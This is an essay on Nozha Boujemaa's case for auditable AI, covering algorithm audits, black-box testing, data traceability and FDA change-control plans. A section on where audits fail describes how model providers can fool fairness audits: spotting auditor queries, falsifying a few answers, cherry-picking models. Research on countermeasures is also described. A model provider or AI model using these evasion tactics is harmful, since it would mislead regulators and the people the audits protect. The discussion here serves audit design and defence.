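# Nozha Boujemaa's argument for auditable, accountable AI and algorithm audits

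## Why Boujemaa says trust in AI needs proof

Nozha Boujemaa is a computer scientist who has argued since the late 2010s that trust in artificial intelligence must rest on evidence people can check. Users learn very little about how a product behaves from a company's charter promising fair and ethical AI. She wants systems that people can trace, test and audit. An algorithm audit is a structured examination of an algorithmic system against stated criteria. Either the system's maker or an outsider may carry it out, and much of her argument depends on which of them does.

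Boujemaa became known for her work on image search, software that finds pictures by what they show. She worked at Inria, France's national research institute for digital science, which says she led its IMEDIA research group for over ten years. According to her profile at aivancity, a French school of AI where she is an expert professor, she directed Inria's Saclay research centre from 2010 to 2015, then founded DATAIA, an institute for data science, AI and society, and ran it from 2017 to 2019. During her time at DATAIA, she also led TransAlgo, Inria's platform for algorithmic transparency, and became vice-chair of the High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG), which advised the European Commission. She joined the medical-imaging company Median Technologies in 2019 and later ran digital ethics and responsible AI for IKEA's retail business. She has co-chaired expert groups at the OECD, an intergovernmental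 organisation of mostly wealthy countries, including its current group on AI risk and accountability. The OECD's *Nozha Boujemaa* page lists her current post as Digital Trust Officer at the sports retailer Decathlon.

Boujemaa has left little in writing about audits for someone with her career. aivancity lists her as a columnist on AI for *Le Monde* from 2018, but none of the columns appear in open searches. Her argument appears mainly in a few sentences in the press and in her slide decks on SlideShare. One deck, on regulation, is undated but comes from 2019 or later. The slides leave out steps in the reasoning, so readers who want the full argument have to supply some of them.

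### What the words mean

The handiest example comes from Orange's *Algorithms to keep other algorithms in line!*, an undated article from her DATAIA years on the telecoms company's website. A satnav recommends a route. How does the driver know whether it is the fastest one, or one that leads past places of commercial interest? (The article has an unclosed quotation mark around this point, so the example is probably Boujemaa's own, but not certainly.)

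Suppose a consumer group suspects a satnav of favouring certain shops. It could audit the satnav, with speed as the stated criterion, by requesting several hundred journeys, comparing each recommended route with the quickest one available, and counting how often the detours pass the same chains.

A satnav is auditable if someone can examine its algorithms, its data and the process by which the company designed it. If the company has thrown away last year's maps and kept no notes on how the satnav weighs journey time against other factors, even an examiner with full permission will find little to examine. Traceability is the record-keeping that prevents this. Good records let someone reconstruct how the satnav was built and why it sent a particular driver down a particular road.

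Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or organisation to answer for what a system does, so somebody at the satnav company must explain the detours and put them right. Transparency is openness about the data a system uses, the way it behaves and the criteria behind its decisions. A satnav that labels a route "sponsored" is transparent on that point even if nobody audits it and nobody is accountable for it. Contributors to the OECD's AI site, writing about the young auditing industry, noted that people often use the terms accountability and transparency interchangeably.

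### The argument

Written out as premises and a conclusion, Boujemaa's case runs roughly as follows.

1. The maker of a digital service knows much more about it than its users do.
2. An algorithm carries choices, through its decision parameters and through the data it learned from. Running on data does not make it objective.
3. Users therefore cannot judge a service by its maker's word.
4. So trust in the service requires proof.

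Boujemaa calls the gap in knowledge between maker and user "information asymmetry", and in the Orange article she says the idea behind her work on transparency is to end it. She counts professionals as well as ordinary citizens among the consumers at a disadvantage. A firm that buys software to sort job applications may know as little about how it works as the applicants do.

A diner can usually tell when a meal is bad and eat elsewhere next time, but a driver could use the satnav every day for years and be no better able to tell whether it serves her or the shops. She sees only the route it gives her, not the faster one, so if the trip takes three minutes too long, the delay looks like traffic.

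On her slides, Boujemaa calls algorithms "encapsulated opinions" and says the opinions can enter through decision parameters and learning data. A decision parameter is a number or rule that somebody sets, such as how many extra minutes a driver should accept to avoid a toll. Learning data are the examples from which a machine-learning system derives its behaviour, and somebody chose those too, even if only because they were available. In the same Orange article, the AI researcher Laurence Devillers explains that data matter more than they used to. Developers wrote the rules for early expert systems, and anyone could verify them fairly easily. With statistical learning, masses of data gradually replaced human knowledge, and bias can now enter through the data as well as through the developers.

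It is a stretch to attribute some AI failures to "opinion". Devillers mentions image-recognition software that may fail to identify an animal when the background changes or a few pixels are missing. That error doesn't reflect the view of anyone at the company, but it still counts against the idea that a data-driven system is objective, and Boujemaa's argument depends on rejecting that idea.

Boujemaa says users are owed what she calls "Proof of Trust". The phrase is slightly off, since trust is an attitude and people can trust a thing for no reason. An audit could support a claim that the system deserves trust, which seems to be what she means.

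Boujemaa's slides also distinguish "ethical" from "responsible". She most likely means that ethics concerns the values a system respects, while responsibility concerns who answers for it when it goes wrong. A satnav company could adopt an admirable code of ethics and still have nobody assigned to handle complaints about detours. It could also answer every complaint promptly even though the whole purpose of its product is questionable. A company that shows it has good values has therefore shown only part of what a user would want to know.

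She also distinguishes transparency from publishing source code. Code alone explains less than people expect, especially in machine learning, where much of a system's behaviour comes from data. The satnav's published code might instruct it to pick the route with the lowest cost, while a separate file defines "cost" and includes the discount for roads near paying partners. Most drivers could not understand these files even if all of them were published. A company can also give an examiner access to code, data and design notes without releasing them to its competitors, which somewhat weakens the usual objection about trade secrets.

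### Does the conclusion follow?

Users who know less than the maker have good reason to distrust its word when it has something to gain. If the satnav company earns money from detours, its assurance that there are none is almost useless as evidence, because the company would say the same thing whether or not it was true.

It is harder to show that trust therefore requires proof. People step into lifts without asking for proof, though they know far less about the lift than its manufacturer does. They trust it partly because an inspector visits, which resembles an audit, but also because lifts very rarely fall and the manufacturer would face heavy liability for an accident. Since liability and track record can also give people reason to trust a manufacturer, information asymmetry alone cannot show that audits are the only remedy.

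The best reply open to Boujemaa is that liability and track record work when people can see the harm. Everyone hears about a falling lift, but the driver who loses three minutes does not sue and may well leave a good review, and a job applicant whom a biased program ranks low will usually assume other applicants were stronger. Somebody has to expose such harm before courts or customers can react. Audits are not the only way to do this, since a leak or a good journalist can too, but the need for exposure is some reason to examine these systems routinely.

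Her case is even stronger for public services, because users cannot switch to another provider. Orange cites the outcry in France over Admission Post-Bac, an algorithm that helped place students on university courses and was criticized as opaque. Students who distrusted it had no other system to apply through. Outsiders now try to provide some of the missing information about such systems. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 5* (2026) records a hearing with Soizic Pénicaud, co-founder of the Observatoire des algorithmes publics, which compiles information on the algorithms French administrations use.

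Most drivers can no more check an audit report than they can check the code, so in practice they stop relying on the company and start relying on the auditor. This helps them only if the auditor would have reported any bad results. An independent audit, done by a body that neither built nor operates the system and can reach its own findings, has a fair chance of meeting that condition. If the satnav company audits its own routes and reports no problems, drivers are back to taking its word, which they shouldn't do if Boujemaa's premises are right. The company can answer this objection in part by publishing its method and results in enough detail for others to repeat the test. Even so, Boujemaa's premises support independent audits much better than they support audits in general.

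Learned systems strengthen Boujemaa's case for testing because their makers can be unaware of their flaws. The makers of the image software probably did not know that a few missing pixels would defeat it. If so, they could not have warned their customers, and an audit would have had to discover the flaw. Testing is therefore needed even if every company is honest.

"Proof" is too strong a word, though. Several hundred test journeys give evidence only about those journeys, and the company may update the software the following week. The auditor also has to choose a criterion, such as whether the satnav should find the fastest route, the one that burns the least fuel, or the one that keeps lorries away from a school. If algorithms encapsulate opinions, so do the standards for judging them. An audit can establish that a system departs from its stated criterion, but deciding whether that criterion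 was right takes argument, and sometimes politics.

### What the expert group wrote about audits

Boujemaa's best-known connection with these ideas is the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a committee document. The European Commission set up the committee, the AI HLEG, in June 2018 with 52 members. The group published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the Guidelines on 8 April 2019. According to the OECD profile, Boujemaa led their development, but 52 people negotiated the text, so it is weak evidence of what she would have written alone.

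The group did share her impatience with declared principles. Nathalie Smuha (2019), the lawyer who coordinated the group at the Commission, explains in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that the members wanted to go beyond another list of principles, because adherence to voluntary guidelines could turn into "an empty PR-exercise". They therefore derived seven requirements for AI systems from four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability), then turned the requirements into a list of practical questions for the people who build and deploy the systems. Traceability comes under the transparency requirement, and auditability under accountability, which also covers reporting negative impacts, handling trade-offs, and redress for people a system has harmed.

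The summary on the European Commission's page for its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) gives auditability "a key role" in accountability, especially in critical applications. The fuller clause is paraphrased in PANELFIT's *Ethical principles*, guidance from a European project on the law and ethics of information technology. It is more guarded in general, with evaluation by internal and external auditors, and the availability of their reports, described as things that "can contribute" to trustworthiness. But applications that affect fundamental rights, including safety-critical ones, "should be open to independent auditing". Under the same clause, companies need not always disclose their business models or intellectual property.

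Being open to an independent audit is a weaker condition than having had one, since a company could keep perfect records, accept any auditor, and satisfy the clause for years without being audited. Outside the sensitive applications, the clause does not distinguish between internal and external auditors.

Boujemaa sums this up on a slide as "Accountability through Auditability", which gives audits more weight than the committee did. In the Guidelines, auditability is one of several components of accountability. An audit that exposes the satnav's detours does not compensate drivers or identify the manager who must answer for those detours. Someone can also be accountable without an audit, as when the law makes a manufacturer pay for damage even if nobody can reconstruct the cause. The slogan is easier to defend as a claim about evidence, namely that it is hard to hold anyone accountable for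 a system nobody can examine.

The committee's follow-up leaned towards self-checking. After a pilot phase in 2019, it released the final version of its question list in July 2020. The European Commission describes the list as a self-assessment checklist for developers and deployers. aivancity dates Boujemaa's term as vice-chair to 2018–2019, before the final version came out, so the checklist may not reflect her preference.

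### Self-regulation or outside control

Boujemaa writes in her slides that traceability fosters self-regulation, but she also calls for tools to empower regulators. The first point suggests that companies would keep good records and correct themselves, while the second suggests that public authorities would be able to find out what companies had not corrected.

Self-regulation and outside inspection can fit together, much as they do in taxation. A business keeps its own books and calculates its own tax, and it takes some care because an inspector may ask to see the books. On that reading, traceability supplies the books and the regulator's tools let the inspector read them. Boujemaa's line about self-regulation could also be taken to mean that good enough records make inspection unnecessary, which many companies would like. But that fits poorly with her premise that users cannot rely on the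 maker's word, since they would still be relying on it if only the maker ever checked the records.

In her quoted remarks, Boujemaa does not specify who should do the auditing. She told Orange that TransAlgo's ultimate objective was to "develop algorithms that can audit the behaviour of other algorithms" and to promote systems that are "accountable-by-design". Accountable by design means that developers build a system from the start to comply with legal and ethical rules and to allow checking. A regulator could run the auditing software, but the satnav company could also run it on its own product before a launch.

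The explicit wording on independent audits comes from the AI HLEG. Boujemaa shares responsibility for it as vice-chair, and her call to equip regulators also supports checks from outside the firm. Neither amounts to her saying, in her own name, that a system should pass an independent audit before anyone trusts it. Her premises would justify that stronger demand, at least for systems whose makers profit from harms that users cannot see.

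## Software and other tools for auditing algorithms

Boujemaa wants software to do much of an independent auditor's work, and she spoke to Orange about algorithms that audit other algorithms. She doesn't explain why in her quoted remarks, but the obvious reason is that there is too much to check by hand. Vie publique's *Modalités de régulation des algorithmes de traitement des contenus*, a French government report of May 2016, describes how staff at 16 German consumer centres checked online services manually, sending queries at different hours and from different devices. In the United States, a member of the Federal Trade Commission complained that the agency had spent nearly four years studying one use of credit scores, in car insurance, and could not study every score that way.

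Software could already do some of this in 2016. AdFisher, from researchers at Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, linked the information that online trackers collect about people to the adverts those people see. FairTest, from Columbia, let developers search their own products for unwanted associations. So an algorithm that audits another can be simple, such as a program that requests a thousand routes from a satnav and counts the shops along them.

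### TransAlgo

The first recommendation in the Vie publique report was a collaborative scientific platform to develop software and methods for testing algorithms. France's Digital Republic bill had originally included a website where citizens could compare their views of online platforms, but the Senate removed it, and the report proposed a platform run by researchers instead. The state would fund it, and companies could volunteer data and test cases. The report also recommended tools to help developers make their products "responsible by design", which is close to Boujemaa's "accountable by design".

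Inria proposed TransAlgo after the bill became law in 2016, according to *Can Everyday AI be Ethical?* by Besse, Castets-Renard and colleagues. The paper describes TransAlgo as a shared archive for automatic tools from five working groups. The groups covered ranking and recommendation; machine learning, including bias and explanation; data protection; the measurement of communication networks; and online influence, from misinformation to nudging. The government report probably helped to bring TransAlgo about, judging by the timing and by how closely TransAlgo resembles the platform in the report.

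Boujemaa (2018), the initiative's project leader, presented it in Grenoble in a talk titled *Transparency and Accountability of Algorithmic Systems*. The abstract defines an algorithmic system as data and algorithms together, which fits her distinction between transparency and publishing source code.

It is hard to establish what TransAlgo produced. *Transalgo and DataIA* (2017), a conference item, is listed in one research index without a summary. Open searches turn up no tool that TransAlgo released and no announcement that it had closed. Boujemaa's move to industry in 2019 may partly explain this. TransAlgo is therefore good evidence of what she wanted to build, but tells us almost nothing about whether it would work.

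### Regalia

Inria kept working on the problem through its Regalia project, which develops black-box audits. In these audits, an auditor sends inputs to a system and studies the outputs without seeing the code or data. In 2022, Inria researcher Rottembourg set out four requirements for such an audit. The queries must be statistically representative, and the platform must not be able to recognise them as fake. They must also cover enough of the system's behaviour to catch any serious harm, and be few enough to keep the load on the platform and the auditor's computing time reasonable.

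These demands conflict because covering more behaviour takes more queries, which cost more and are easier to spot. Rottembourg suggests borrowing from the mathematics of the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler uses the winnings so far to decide which slot machine to try next. An auditor could likewise use early results to decide where to look harder.

Inria's *Réponse à la consultation publique sur l’accès aux données des plateformes* (2023), written for the French media regulator Arcom, describes Regalia as a pilot project. RNSR's *REGALIA Régulation de l'Intelligence Artificielle* (2025), an entry in the national register of research units, gives 2025 as the unit's year of creation and labels it "closed", which could mean that the work has ended or only that its administrative form has changed.

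The contact in that entry, Jean-Michel Loubes, also co-wrote the paper describing TransAlgo's working groups and offered tools for the machine learning group, so the two projects share at least one researcher. But nobody appears to have described Regalia as TransAlgo's successor, and Rottembourg doesn't mention TransAlgo.

### A black-box audit, step by step

The auditor first chooses a property precise enough to test. Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan (2022), in *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law*, use a flight-search site as their example. If the site claims to rank flights by price, a more expensive flight should never appear above a cheaper one, and a single counterexample proves a violation. Finding no counterexample proves much less, because an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible searches. If 1% of searches broke the rule, 300 random searches would still have about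 a 5% chance of missing every violation.

If a site promises only to show the most "relevant" flights, an auditor has no rule to check. Le Merrer and colleagues suggest collecting many of the site's rankings, training a surrogate model to imitate them, and studying the surrogate. Such an audit might have exposed how American Airlines used the old SABRE reservation system to push competitors' flights onto the second page. But a surrogate has its own training data and errors, so Boujemaa's point that algorithms encapsulate opinions applies to it as much as to the system under audit. A short script that counts shops is easier to inspect, because anyone who can program can read it.

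Boujemaa's satnav example falls somewhere between these cases. A single slow route proves little because traffic estimates differ, so the auditor needs to test statistically whether recommended routes pass paying shops more often than the fastest routes do.

The auditor should sample queries from the journeys people really make, at the hours they make them, and will also need a list of the shops that pay, which the company may refuse to supply. The auditor records each route with the time and the app version, because both traffic and software change. As a reference, the auditor independently computes the fastest routes using separate traffic data.

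Then the auditor has to judge the difference. Suppose, purely as an illustration with invented figures, that 30% of recommended routes pass a paying shop, against 25% of the independently computed fastest routes. If the two sets of routes come from separate random samples of journeys, the number needed in each is roughly

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.21+0.1875)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}250$$

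Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if there were no real gap, the audit would still report one 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the audit would detect a real gap of this size four times in five. With 300 routes in each sample, it would fail to detect the gap about seven times in ten. If the gap were half as large, the number of routes needed would be roughly four times as high.

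An auditor can use fewer journeys by comparing the recommended and fastest routes for the same journey, since journeys where both routes pass a paying shop, or neither does, add nothing to the difference between them. If only the recommended route passes a paying shop on 7% of journeys, and only the fastest route does on 2%, the gap is still five points, and about 280 journeys would be enough to detect it.

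A significant gap would not show that money caused it. Shops cluster on main roads, and a satnav might choose main roads because their journey times are easier to predict. The auditor could check by also counting similar shops that don't pay. If the gap is just as large for those shops, the commercial explanation looks weak.

The company can also dispute the reference. The Vie publique report describes how France's consumer authority investigated a website that ranked tourist establishments. Investigators gathered the public data, applied the criteria the company advertised, and tried several weightings where those criteria were vague. None of their rankings matched the published one. The company replied that its algorithm also considered the age of each review and calculated to 16 decimal places. The test showed that something was wrong but not what, so the authority had to rely on all of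 its evidence to secure a prosecution for misleading commercial practice.

### Where these audits fail

An audit can mislead if the auditor chooses the wrong queries, even when the calculations are correct. Loubes and Risser (2025) warn in slides on bias in debt recovery that different subsamples of the same test data produce different measures of bias, so a subsample cannot certify an algorithm. Similarly, a satnav audit based mostly on night-time trips across Paris would be of little use to commuters in Brittany.

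Deliberate evasion is harder to deal with. A document on Vie publique, the French state's information site, justifies unannounced checks on digital platforms by citing the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars ran cleaner during emissions tests. For such checks, PEReN, a state unit of technical experts, builds black-box tests that work entirely from outside the platform.

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar online case, from a 2025 Reuters investigation of Meta's public library of adverts. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam adverts, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the scams that came up. As a result, the regulators saw a cleaner platform than other searches would have shown.

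In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) ran simulated audits to measure how much a company could hide this way. They trained some models on 2018 census data from Minnesota to predict whether a person had a job, and others on photographs of celebrities to predict features such as smiling. They measured unfairness as the difference in how often a model answered yes, between white people and everyone else in the census data and between men and women in the photographs. The simulated company saw all the auditor's queries at once and altered its answers to shrink the difference. The auditor had correct answers to the same queries and accused the company of cheating if too many of its answers were wrong.

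The company could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points. As the number of queries rose from 100 to 5,000, the difference the company could hide fell towards zero for smiling, but some of it remained in the other three cases. Smiling is easy to recognise, so honest models make few mistakes and false answers stand out. Honest models make many more mistakes when they predict from census data who has a job, so a cheating company can pass off false answers as ordinary errors.

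The auditor's set of correct answers is useful only while it stays private. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that if some set of answers would look both fair and honest, a company that knows the auditor's test can always find such a set. An auditor committed to openness should therefore publish the test data only after the audit is over. The simulation assumes the worst case, though, and a satnav company would have more trouble spotting requests that came one at a time from volunteers' phones.

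A company may also need very few false answers to cheat an audit. Suppose an auditor sends 400 queries, split evenly between two groups. Godinot and colleagues calculate that a company exceeding the permitted gap by one percentage point can pass by changing two answers, because each change moves a group's rate by half a point. They propose making the company answer a much larger set of questions while encryption hides which answers the auditor will use. The company then has to falsify many more answers to be confident of passing, and the auditor is more likely to catch a false one by comparing it with an answer that ordinary users received.

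Deeper access would fix some of these weaknesses. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) compares what auditors can detect at different levels of disclosure. Auditors who can only query a model from outside cannot detect that a developer edited its parameters by hand after training, but auditors with access to both the training data and the code can. Cherry-picking is harder to catch, because a developer might train many models and submit only the one that looks best, and retraining that model from the same code and data would reveal nothing wrong. To address this, the developer can register its plan for choosing a model in advance, so that auditors can check the result against it.

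In the satnav example, an auditor with access to the code and settings could check whether the software favours roads near shops that pay the company. With logs of the routes drivers received, the auditor would not have to guess which journeys are representative, and the company would find it harder to change the satnav's behaviour for the audit, provided it had kept the logs and handed over genuine ones.

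Companies often share less than that, citing privacy. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits*, simulated audits with data of varying completeness and quality. Incomplete data made auditors more likely to underestimate disparities between groups, and synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) tended to hide them. Auditors could measure fairness accurately using group totals with a little random noise added to protect individuals, but could not use these totals to find out why a disparity existed. The researchers favour both publishing such totals and letting auditors analyse the real, complete records in a secure environment.

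Even a sound audit may be of little use in court, and it may expose the auditor to legal action, because websites often ban automated testing in their terms of use. Le Merrer and colleagues, writing about French law in 2022, conclude that an auditor needs a right to audit, from either the law or the platform. They add that a judge may reject results if the auditor used people's data unlawfully, for instance by feeding CVs from the web into a recruitment system. Invented CVs avoid that problem but carry less weight as evidence. These obstacles support Boujemaa's call to empower regulators, because a public authority can have legal powers that a volunteer lacks.

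### The OECD's framework of tools

Many of the tools organisations offer for trustworthy AI are not audit software. Boujemaa co-chaired the working group that produced the OECD's *Tools for trustworthy AI* (2021), a framework for comparing such tools. The group first surveyed what people were doing to make AI trustworthy and analysed more than 75 responses. The OECD's *What are the tools for implementing trustworthy AI?* explains that the group sorted the tools into technical ones, such as software that detects bias, procedural ones, such as guidelines for managing risk, and educational ones.

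The framework covers seven dimensions of each tool: a basic description, origin, category, scope, fit with international AI principles, potential for adoption, and incentives for use. The group tried it out on four examples: LinkedIn's open-source toolkit for reducing bias, a Danish government game that teaches businesses about responsible AI, a Norwegian trade-union project on AI in the workplace, and a certification programme from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE).

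None of the seven dimensions covers whether a tool works. The OECD's *From principles to practice* acknowledges that the framework is "not designed to assess the quality or completeness" of any tool. Adoption potential is the closest, as it covers how mature a tool is and whether anyone keeps it up to date, but people can maintain a poor tool for years. Two bias detectors could have almost identical entries even if one caught most cases of discrimination and the other hardly any.

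This matters most for programmes like the IEEE's, because a certificate looks like the kind of proof Boujemaa asks for. The OECD classes the programme as procedural and says it provides codes of conduct for particular sectors. A customer would also need to know what the assessors examined, who paid them, and how often applicants fail, because a certificate provides little information about the product if no one ever fails.

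In 2021 the OECD had promised but not yet opened a public database of tools, which later became its Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI. Users were to fill in a form about each tool, and the announcements did not mention anyone testing the tools first. A catalogue like this can help a company find a bias detector it would otherwise have missed, but customers cannot learn what the tool found just from hearing that the company used one from the OECD's list.

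## Data governance and traceability as conditions of an audit

Even with excellent software, an auditor may learn little if the company has kept poor records of its data. On her slides, Boujemaa calls data governance "key". Data governance covers the rules and practices for choosing, documenting, protecting and monitoring the data a system uses. She points out that developers often share machine-learning algorithms openly but not the data.

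If two firms download the same free program for ranking job applicants, and one trains it on the CVs of engineers in Lyon while the other uses the CVs of shop staff across Europe, their systems may rank the same applicant quite differently. The code is identical, but training turns each firm's data into a different set of numerical weights, possibly millions of them. An auditor who reads the code learns how the firms trained their systems but very little about what the systems learned. With the weights, she could run the systems herself, but she couldn't read the weights as she would read rules.

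A black-box audit can detect bias without data governance or traceability. An outsider could send 500 pairs of CVs to each hiring system and find that one ranks women lower, without seeing any training data. But she couldn't tell the firm whether to collect more women's CVs, drop a variable or abandon the project, because a skewed sample, biased past decisions and a programming error could all produce the same gap. She also wouldn't know whether her result still applied after the next retraining. Boujemaa's claim that audits require data governance and traceability therefore holds best for audits that look for a cause or whose results are meant to last.

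Boujemaa also warns that available data are not always usable. A hospital may own a million scans and be unable to use most of them because nobody recorded the final diagnosis. She was probably thinking of people who build AI systems, but auditors have the same problem. A company can hand over all its logs, but the auditor cannot interpret them if nobody remembers what the column "score_b2" means.

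### Which records reveal which faults

Boujemaa's slides list several faults in data: poor selection, outdated or incomplete records, unrepresentative samples and malicious corruption. She adds two design faults, repeating historical bias and treating correlation as causation. She doesn't match each fault to a record, but the hiring program shows how an auditor might do so.

Firms often select data poorly because they use what is convenient. Suppose the firm deleted the CVs of rejected applicants and trained the program only on people it hired. A record of where the data came from and what the firm left out would be enough to reveal this. Dates reveal outdated data, such as CVs from 2012 that teach the program to reward skills nobody needs now. Incomplete records are harder to notice. If the firm has no performance ratings for people who quit within a year, the ratings omit some of its worst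 hires, which raises the average. The auditor needs a count of missing entries for each field, preferably split by group.

To check whether a sample is representative, she compares the people in the data with the people the system will judge. If women make up 15% of the training CVs but 45% of applicants, the program has had few examples of strong female applicants' CVs to learn from.

Someone who wanted to sabotage the program or favour certain applicants could add false records to the training data. A change log shows who altered the data and when, provided that person couldn't also edit the log. The firm can also store a cryptographic hash of each version, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters even one entry. The auditor recomputes the hash and compares it with the stored one. This can't reveal false records that were already in the file when the firm first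 computed the hash. To look for those, the auditor has to check a sample of entries against the original CVs.

An auditor will not find historical bias in figures on the data's composition. Suppose managers used to reject qualified women, and the firm trains the program on a complete, balanced and recent sample of their decisions. The program learns to reject qualified women, and it does well in tests if the firm counts a prediction as correct whenever it matches the managers' decision. The auditor therefore needs to know how the firm defined a "good applicant". She also needs separate test results for men and women, measured against something other than the managers' decisions. Later job performance is the obvious measure, but the firm has that data only for people it hired.

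Treating correlation as causation is a mistake in reasoning, so a record of the data alone seldom reveals it. For example, a hiring program might favour rowers because past hires who rowed at university did well, but rowing may go with expensive schools and have nothing to do with the job. An auditor who saw rowing in the list of input variables would suspect the mistake. Lower accuracy in tests from a country where hardly anyone rows could strengthen that suspicion, although accuracy can drop for other reasons.

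The firm writes all these records itself, which is awkward for an argument that starts from distrust of the firm's own claims. The records are most useful when an auditor can test them, for instance by retraining the program on the recorded data and checking whether it produces similar rankings.

### Medical software that keeps learning

A change log matters most when a system changes by itself. Boujemaa's example is medical software that keeps learning after a regulator approves it, so the product in use a year later may differ from the one the regulator examined. She has worked in this field at Median Technologies.

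In an invented example, a manufacturer tests breast cancer detection software on mammograms from 1,000 women with cancer, 900 of them over 50. The software finds 810 cancers among the older women and 80 among the 100 younger ones, or 89% overall. It then learns for a year from clinics whose patients are nearly all over 50. On the same test, it now finds 846 cancers among the older women but only 65 among the younger, or 91% overall. A log that recorded only the overall score would show an improvement, even though the software now misses 35 cancers in younger women instead of 20.

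Boujemaa presented the problem through a consultation by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews many medical devices before companies may sell them. *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, the agency's discussion paper of April 2019, distinguished "locked" algorithms from adaptive ones. A locked algorithm always gives the same result for the same input, while an adaptive one may give a different result after an update. The FDA had typically authorised only locked algorithms. A major change to an algorithm required a new review, which is workable for a yearly update but not for software that learns every night. The FDA therefore had to decide when a continuously learning device should come back for review.

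It proposed that manufacturers describe in advance how they expected their software to change and how they would control the risks. The FDA would review this plan together with the device. Such a plan could not cover every change. For example, a company whose software used skin images to manage the healing of scars could not rely on its plan to start diagnosing melanoma, where a mistake would be far more serious.

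Congress wrote these "predetermined change control plans" into law in December 2022. The FDA issued final, non-binding guidance on them two years later, and the current version dates from August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that a manufacturer with an authorised plan can make the changes it covers without a new marketing application for each one.

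The earlier version, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), gives the details. A plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol includes pass marks, which the manufacturer sets beforehand. Test data should be independent of the training data and should generally come from different sites, which helps catch software that has learned the quirks of one hospital's scanner. Automatic updates are eligible, though the FDA suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for them. The software must keep its intended use. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new application, and a manufacturer that departs from its plan may face seizure of the product or an injunction.

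The mammogram software update would have failed under a plan with a separate pass mark for women under 50, but passed under one with only an overall pass mark.

The FDA now reviews a range of possible products instead of a single fixed one, which largely answers Boujemaa's worry. This approach also depends on traceability. The manufacturer must document each change, and the FDA wants it to produce and keep the evidence it would otherwise have submitted. But once the FDA has approved the criteria, the manufacturer mostly audits itself. It runs the tests, and the FDA does not intend to review again whether changes already made under the plan were adequate, even when the manufacturer later applies to make some other change.

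In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which the law firm Arnold & Porter summarizes in *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). These devices often run on a model from another company, which may update it. A manufacturer can't log a change it doesn't know about, and the FDA asked how manufacturers should detect such changes. It also asked whether it might accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Change control plans are one option among several. Comments closed on 19 October, and the agency received more than 500, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The discussion paper changes no rules, and Covington (2026), another law firm, warns that formal policy could be months or years away.

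### Traceability at IKEA and Decathlon

Boujemaa had a chance to apply her ideas at Ingka Group, the largest IKEA retailer. In *Nozha Boujemaa shares her views on WEF Digital Trust Report*, on the company's website, Boujemaa (2022) listed what IKEA was doing to earn trust. One item was a proof of concept (a small trial) for customer service support with "data observability and traceability". Data observability usually means continuously monitoring data as they move through a company's systems, so that staff notice when a feed stops or its values look wrong. Traceability would let them work out afterwards which data a particular answer to a customer was based on.

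She gave the trial two aims, responsible use of customer data and more efficient operations. She also wrote that IKEA was building such capabilities into the foundations of Ingka's data platform, which suggests that she wanted more than a one-off experiment. Automation would be necessary at that scale. In an interview with the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, Ingka's Francesco Marzoni said that an AI model processes an order every five seconds to choose where to ship it from. That is a different system, but it alone makes about 17,000 decisions a day, too many to document by hand.

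The trial's results do not appear to be public. Boujemaa was describing work in progress, and she didn't say in her post how many customer queries the trial covered, what faults it found or whether anyone outside the company examined it. Ingka later announced an AI task force and a programme to train more than 3,000 staff in AI during 2024. Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Ikea stores owner Ingka Group makes commitment* lists Ingka's promises, among them transparent and accountable decisions across the life of an AI system. Boujemaa thinks declared principles like these are insufficient, and they don't show whether the trial worked.

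Even less is public about her work at Decathlon. Her biography for the World Retail Congress lists her as the company's global vice-president for AI innovation and trust, and another, for a technology event, says she leads a research programme on generative AI for customer experience. Open searches turn up no audit, tool or paper from that programme. This is unsurprising, since retailers rarely publish their internal checks, but it leaves her argument without a public example from either company.

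### Audits and privacy law

Customer records are personal data, and Boujemaa, a member of the OECD expert group on AI, data and privacy, notes that transparency tools can conflict with data-protection law. An auditor checking whether a hiring program disadvantages an ethnic minority has to know, or guess, which applicants belong to that minority. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to data on ethnicity, health and religion, and many firms never ask for this information. A firm that avoids collecting it can sincerely say that it has no evidence of discrimination.

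Data protection law also limits traceability. A firm should keep the data it used so that an auditor can reconstruct the system, but the GDPR forbids keeping personal data longer than needed, and people can often have theirs erased. If 200 applicants have their CVs deleted, nobody can rebuild the training set exactly, and the stored hash no longer matches the data. The firm can at least log how many entries it deleted, when and why, so that an auditor can tell a lawful deletion from tampering.

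Much of the conflict is avoidable because many useful records contain little or no personal data. Sources, dates, version numbers, hashes and the composition of a large dataset identify almost no one. Simulations by Zaccour and colleagues showed that group totals with a little random noise added can also reveal a disparity. Finding its cause, however, requires individual records.

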